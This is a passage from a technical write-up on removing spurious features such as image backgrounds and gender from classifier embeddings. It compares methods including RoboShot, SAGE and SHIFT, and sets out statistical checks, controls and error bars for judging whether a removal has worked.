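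On Waterbirds with ALIGN, DAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 50.3% for the unedited classifier and 41.0% for RoboShot. ALIGN's image embeddings therefore separate birds from backgrounds well enough, and the overlap that lowered RoboShot's accuracy is in the directions taken from text. A direction estimated from labelled images might well have worked. On CelebA with the smaller CLIP, however, DAT reached 78.5%, slightly below the unedited classifier's 78.9%.

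Two figures need care. The unedited smaller CLIP scores 41.4% here and 27.9% in the tests by Adila and colleagues, so RoboShot's gain is either 13 or 26.5 points depending on the baseline. For the CLIP model with a ResNet-50, the paper gives RoboShot a worst-group accuracy of 69.6%, an average of 96.1% and a gap of 42.5 points, which do not add up. (The rerun by Ye and colleagues gave 27.6%.)

### How much the wording of the class names matters

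The difference in baselines probably comes from the prompts. The class embeddings are the frozen head of a zero-shot classifier, so changing the prompt template changes the weights on the bird and the background. SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, uses this without removing any features. For each image, it tries 80 templates, such as "a photo of a landbird", and computes the gap between the highest and lowest class similarity for each one. It then classifies the image with the template that gives the largest gap.

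The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for SAGE, for a randomly chosen template and for an average over all 80.

| Network | All 80 templates | Random template | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 48.4% | 45.8% | 41.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 23.5% | 34.2% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| ALIGN | 46.1% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| AltCLIP | 29.6% | 34.1% | 42.6% |

For the smaller CLIP, the choice among the same 80 templates changed worst-group accuracy by 22.5 points, the same amount that removal gained for that network in the RoboShot experiments. Averaged over five networks, SAGE reached 44.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 41.5% for RoboShot and 38.4% for TIE* when the same researchers reran those two methods. On CelebA, SAGE reached 80.6%, RoboShot 79.5% and TIE* 69.8%.

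Ye and colleagues argue that a template that relies on the spurious feature brings the two classes close together, so a large gap indicates a good template. In the two-axis model, this is only sometimes true. If a template has weight a on the bird and b on the background, the gap for a typical conflicting image is proportional to |a − b|, which is large whenever either feature dominates. A template with weights 0.5 and 1.5 would therefore have a larger gap than one with weights 1 and 0.2, but give the wrong answer. The rule works if most templates with large gaps favour the bird. The equivalent condition seems to hold on CelebA, where larger gaps went with higher worst-group accuracy in all five networks. The rule fails for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where a random template did better.

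Sensitivity to the template can also be used to test removal. In the two-axis model, worst-group accuracy after removal does not depend on the head's weights, provided the direction does not invert them. Good removal should therefore make the choice of template matter less. The evidence so far is discouraging. For RoboShot with the smaller CLIP on Waterbirds, Adila and colleagues report 54.4%, while Ye and colleagues measured 39.3%. Different templates or different answers from the language model could explain the gap, and separating the two explanations would require testing many templates with the directions held fixed.

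### Removing readable features from a text classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) removed a spurious feature, gender, from classifiers of profession. They trained a linear head on each of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested each head on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

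No method can use these labels to estimate a gender direction separate from profession, because the examples that differ in gender also differ in profession. Marks and colleagues instead took their directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It trains on general text without labels, and people can often tell what a direction stands for by reading the passages that activate it.

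Their method, SHIFT, first estimates which of these directions most affect the classifier's accuracy. It selected 67 for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers read examples for each direction, judged 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero inside the model. They measured the result with the head frozen and again after retraining the head on the same one-sided data. Gender accuracy in the table is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender when "nurse" counts as female, so 50% means the answer doesn't depend on gender.

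| Classifier | Pythia, worst group | Pythia, gender | Gemma, worst group | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 87.4% | 18.2% | 81.9% |
| Random directions removed | 24.4% | 87.5% | 18.0% | 82.3% |
| Neurons removed | 41.5% | 73.2% | 5.6% | 84.3% |
| SHIFT, frozen head | 76.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, retrained head | 89.0% | 52.0% | 92.9% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 49.4% | 93.1% | 50.6% |

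Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The small model predicts this for directions that the head gives no weight to, and the result is the clearest confirmation here that purely benign error is harmless in itself.

The row for neurons shows the damage from entangled directions. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and removed one for each dictionary direction that SHIFT had removed. Even with the unfair advantage of balanced data, the results were far worse than SHIFT's, and for Gemma they were worse than with no removal. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender also help to recognise the profession, which corresponds to a large tilt in the small model.

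With the head frozen, Gemma's low accuracy on one group probably comes from a misplaced threshold. The published figures imply an average accuracy of about 74.5% over the two conflicting groups, male nurses and female professors. One group was at 50.0%, so the other must have been near 99%. A classifier that still relied on gender would fail on both. Setting the directions to zero instead of their average values shifts every representation by a constant, much as a benign feature with a nonzero mean does after an inexact removal. After retraining, which refits the threshold, worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%.

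Retraining the head could have undone the removal, because a head trained without conflicting examples uses any remaining trace of the spurious feature. After retraining, gender accuracy was within about 2 points of its value with the frozen head, so little of the feature remained for the head to use. This is consistent with the explanation based on correlated labels. The correlation between the labels does not affect directions from a dictionary trained without them, so these directions lack the tilt that a difference of means would have had.

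The formulas for the gain do not apply directly to SHIFT, however, because they describe a projection in a single layer, while SHIFT edits many parts of the model and later layers compute with the edited values. SHIFT also depends on a person's judgement of each direction. The comparison does not include a much simpler edit, deleting pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies, so it does not show how much of the gain requires access to the model's internals.

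### What the gains imply about the angle

Adila and colleagues report accuracies and image-to-text cosines, but not the angle error θ. Their results can therefore test the sign of the predicted changes in accuracy, but not the curve that relates gain to angle. We can still use the model to calculate the angle error that would explain each gain. We set h = 1 and σ = 0.5, gave the head equal weights, and chose the spurious strength that reproduces each worst-group accuracy before removal. The last two columns give the angle error that reproduces the accuracy after removal, for the two extreme kinds of error.

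| Waterbirds classifier | Before | After removal | θ if the error is purely benign | θ if it lies along the bird axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 50.4% | 57° | 35° |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 35.8% | 69° | 41° |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 59.0% | 55° | 34° |
| CLIP, single words | 29.6% | 31.5% | 80° | 44° |
| CLIP, averaged embeddings | 29.6% | 55.1% | 55° | 34° |

Under either assumption, the directions from text are much noisier than the 10–20% at which RoboShot did well in simulation. ALIGN is missing because purely benign error cannot explain its loss. With an equal-weight head, explaining that loss requires a tilt larger than 1 or a shift in the threshold.

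The last two rows allow a rough check of the rule that averaging n independent estimates divides tan²θ by n. If the error is purely benign, tan²θ fell by a factor of about 16, which would correspond to about 16 independent descriptions. The list of related concepts that the researchers requested could plausibly be that long. But the estimate is fragile, because changing the 31.5% by up to one percentage point can put it anywhere between 11 and 35.

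Each row is compatible with two very different angles, so accuracy alone cannot confirm the model. The paired-image comparison that Pahde and colleagues used for timestamps would also work on Waterbirds, because its images combine cut-out birds with separate backgrounds. One could paste each bird onto both a water and a land scene and average the differences between the embeddings. This would give the true background direction, which could then be used to calculate θ and the tilt of any direction taken from text.

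## How to check that a removal has worked

Few datasets let an engineer paste the same object onto two backgrounds and measure the true direction. Usually, the only evidence is how accuracy changes after the removal, and worst-group accuracy can rise even when the removal has not worked. The group may be so small that the rise is due to chance, or the removal may have damaged the classifier, moving its accuracy on that group from below 50% towards the 50% expected from guessing.

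### Separate data for each step

An engineer should use separate sets of images to estimate the direction, fit a new head and measure accuracy. Choosing anything by its results, such as the removal strength or the prompt wording, also requires a validation set.

A popular test trains a new probe to detect the background after removal and counts chance performance as success. The probe needs training images that were not used to fit LEACE, because otherwise LEACE always passes. LEACE equalises the two background averages in its fitting data, so the best linear probe trained on those data gives every image the same score, including new images, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

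In the CelebA experiments in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, probes trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5 after the removal, for all 85 attribute pairs and all four networks. But when probes were trained on one set of images and tested on another, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network, and small neural-network probes averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear probes' scores indicate what a retrained linear head could still use. The neural-network probes' scores matter only if the new head is nonlinear.

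The researchers kept all images of one person or patient in the same part of the data, so no classifier could succeed by recognising someone from its training data. They fitted the task classifiers on the same images they used to fit the removal, which is less strict than it could be. The background averages match exactly in those images, so the new head is trained without the leftover background signal that will be present in later images.

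### Every group, before and after

Average accuracy can rise even when a removal has failed. On CelebA with AltCLIP, for example, Adila and colleagues found that average accuracy rose from 82.3% to 86.1% while worst-group accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

Tracking only the group that was worst at the start can also overstate the improvement. With a tilt of 0.5 in the two-axis model, accuracy on the conflicting groups rises by about 50 points, but worst-group accuracy rises by only 31 because the aligned groups become the worst.

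Such a switch may have happened with the smaller CLIP on Waterbirds, where removal raised worst-group accuracy from 27.9% to 50.4%. Each of the two waterbird groups in the test set has 642 images. Accuracy on 642 images can round to 50.3% or 50.5%, but not to 50.4%, so the worst group after removal was probably a landbird group, which has 2,255 images. The 27.9% before removal is possible for either a waterbird or a landbird group, so the 22.5-point gain may be the difference between the accuracies of two different groups.

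The average classifier score in each group gives more detail than accuracy. Two differences are useful:

- The background effect is the average score over water minus the average over land, computed within each bird type and then averaged.
- The bird effect is the average waterbird score minus the average landbird score, computed within each background and then averaged.

In the two-axis model with equal features and weights, the ratio of the background effect to the bird effect is 1 before removal, 0 after an exact removal and −ε after a removal with tilt ε. A positive ratio means the classifier still relies somewhat on the background, and a negative one means the removal overcorrected. If the average of all four group scores moves away from the decision threshold, the removal has shifted the classifier towards one class.

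### An error bar for the worst group

An accuracy of a, measured on a group of n images, has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). The table applies this formula to the worst-group sizes that Adila and colleagues list for three datasets. Its last column gives a second error, from taking the minimum over groups.

| Dataset | Listed size | Standard error near 50% | Average shortfall of the minimum, four such groups at 80% |
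|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 642 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| CelebA | 180 | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |
| VLCS | 20 | 11.2 points | 9.4 points |

The listed sizes are probably those of the smallest groups, not always those of the least accurate ones. Accuracy on 20 images can only be a multiple of 5%, yet the published worst-group accuracies for VLCS include 20.5% and 4.2%. The 72.7% reported for the smaller CLIP on CelebA is also impossible for a group of 180. The error bars for these results may therefore be narrower than the sizes in the table would imply. A report is more useful if it gives the size of the group whose accuracy it quotes.

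Groups defined by several attributes are often very small. In the diabetes data that *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) analyses, almost half of the groups had fewer than 25 members. For groups that small, an accuracy estimate near 50% has a standard error of at least 10 percentage points.

When the same images serve before and after removal, the error bar on the change can be much smaller than these figures suggest. Suppose removal corrects 40 of 642 predictions and spoils 21. The gain is 3.0 points, and its standard error is

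√(40 + 21 − (40 − 21)²/642) / 642 ≈ 1.2 points

Treating the two accuracies as independent would give about 2.8 points near 50%, and the gain would look like noise.

The minimum over groups is too low on average because it picks out whichever group had bad luck. If four groups of 642 all have a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy averages about 78.4%. The bias is largest when the groups are nearly equal, which is what a good removal aims for, so the measured gain tends to be slightly too small. (Trying many removals on the test set and reporting the best one has the opposite effect.)

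*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) addresses the related problem of measuring how much accuracy differs between groups. It shows that common measures, including the gap between the best and worst group, exaggerate the differences, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which recomputes a measure on random resamples of the data, does not fix this because each resample adds its own noise. The resulting intervals can miss the true value far more often than they should. The paper's correction applies to the variance of accuracy across groups and subtracts the part due to sampling. On a widely used income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

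For worst-group accuracy, a simple remedy is to identify the worst group on validation data and measure its accuracy on test data. This gives an unbiased estimate for that group, but the estimate will be too high for worst-group accuracy if another group is actually the worst.

### Random directions as a control

Any removal deletes part of the embedding, so a control should measure the effect of deletion alone. The usual control removes the same number of random directions, as Marks and colleagues did for SHIFT.

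Removing the same number of random directions is a weak control when that number is small, because almost any real effect will beat it. Removing 12 random directions from a 512-dimensional embedding with equal noise on every axis lowers a frozen head's signal-to-noise ratio by about 1%, and a 10% reduction takes about 97 directions. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found that removing a few random directions never affected the accuracy of language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Beating the control therefore shows that the estimated direction matters to the classifier, but not that it represents the spurious feature, since a direction that points at the bird would also beat it.

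If a classifier's accuracy stays the same or drops only slightly after a removal, that does not prove that the classifier ignores the feature. In the same experiments, the researchers used INLP to remove the directions that predict the task's own answer, although the classifier must use information about that answer. In one model, a probe's accuracy on the answer fell by 37 points, while the classifier's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. In another, the classifier's accuracy fell by 16.5 points. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the embedding holds the same information in many directions and that INLP removed too few of them.

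They also criticise using a single random control. When they deleted all but a few random directions, as few as three sometimes did as well as the full embedding and sometimes did far worse. With this much variation, a single draw can hide a real effect or imitate one. An engineer should draw perhaps 100 random sets and report the whole range.

The control matters most for large removals, because deleting dimensions can by itself raise a very low accuracy. In the Gaussian model, removing half of 512 dimensions at random would raise a group's accuracy from 27.9% to about 34%, because a weaker signal brings accuracy closer to 50%. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* cites earlier evidence that INLP's later rounds can act much like random projections once linear probes can no longer detect the concept.

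A stricter control is to shuffle the background labels within each bird type, estimate a direction from the shuffled labels and remove it. This direction contains the same kind of sampling noise as the real one but no background signal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used shuffled labels to set the score a probe had to exceed for the attribute to count as detectable. On chest radiographs, that score was an AUROC of 0.578, well above the theoretical chance level of 0.5. For directions from text, the equivalent is a pair of phrases unrelated to the task.

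### Re-estimating the direction

The error bars so far treat the direction as fixed. To include the direction's uncertainty, an engineer can re-estimate it from random subsets of an eighth, a quarter and half of the labelled images, and then from all of them, each time using the split-half measure to estimate the angle error and the test images to measure worst-group accuracy.

Plotting accuracy against angle shows what limits the removal. If accuracy is still rising as the angle shrinks to its smallest value, more labels should help. If the curve has levelled off, noise no longer limits the removal. If accuracy falls as the angle shrinks, the direction probably has a tilt that the noise was partly masking, as in the earlier example where worst-group accuracy peaked at around 3,000 images.

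The variance of the estimates should fall roughly as 1/N, the rule that Wenkmann and Garreau tested. If it does not, the sample may be too small for the rule to hold, or training the probe may be adding variation.

The full-sample direction is a poor substitute for the true direction in this plot. With 1,000 images, 768 dimensions and backgrounds two standard deviations apart, the full-sample direction is about 41 degrees from the true direction. A bootstrap estimate is about 33 degrees from the full-sample direction but about 51 degrees from the true direction.

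### Symptoms and causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | How to confirm it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned groups fall sharply | Tilt towards the helpful feature | Half-samples agree, but the background effect is negative | Weight the four groups equally |
| No group changes | Error spread over benign directions, or the wrong concept | Half-samples disagree if the cause is noise and agree if the concept is wrong | More labels or prompts, or a different concept |
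| A new head relearns the feature | Residual signal | A probe with its own training images detects the background | A larger estimation sample, or balanced data for the head |
| All groups fall | Too many directions removed | Accuracy drops as directions are added one by one | Remove fewer directions, and average repeated estimates of one concept |
| One class gains and the other loses on both backgrounds | Shifted threshold | The average of the four group scores has moved | Refit the threshold |

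Accuracy in the aligned groups normally falls slightly even after an exact removal. In the model with both features at strength 1, a purely benign error never lowers it further than exact removal does. Removing even a single direction is enough to lower accuracy in all groups if that direction is nearly parallel to the head's weights, as probably happened with ALIGN.

### From symptom to remedy

Suppose an engineer has 3,000 labelled images in which bird and background agree 95% of the time, and an embedding with 768 entries. The engineer keeps the head frozen, removes the plain difference between the average water and land images, and checks the result on validation data in which the smallest group has 642 images. The table gives the model's predicted accuracies at each stage, with both features at strength 1.

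| Stage | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| Plain difference of means | 70.6% | 77.3% |
| Four groups weighted equally | 98.7% | 90.9% |
| Equal weighting, stronger removal | 95.8% | 95.8% |

The first attempt raises worst-group accuracy by 20.6 points but lowers accuracy on the aligned groups by 29 points. With a standard error of 1.8 points, that loss is too large to be due to chance. The bird effect has shrunk to 9% of its original size, so the removal has taken out most of the signal that the head needs.

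The directions from two half-samples have a cosine of about 0.93, which corresponds to a random error of 11 degrees in the full estimate, so sampling noise is not the main problem. The likely cause is that the bird and background labels agree in 95% of the images, which gives the plain difference a tilt of 0.9. Collecting more images in the same proportions would make the result worse.

Weighting the four groups equally removes the tilt and raises worst-group accuracy to 90.9%. The conflicting groups now have the lowest accuracy. The estimates from the half-samples are also less similar, with a cosine of about 0.60, because the estimate now depends heavily on about 75 images in each conflicting group. This cosine indicates a random error of about 30 degrees.

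With the tilt gone, the engineer can safely increase the removal strength to (1 + 0.60)/(2 × 0.60), or about 1.3. This brings accuracy in all four groups to 95.8%, about what ordinary removal would achieve with 10,000 labelled images. Because the engineer used the validation images to make each of these choices, the accuracy to report is the final version's accuracy on test images not yet used.
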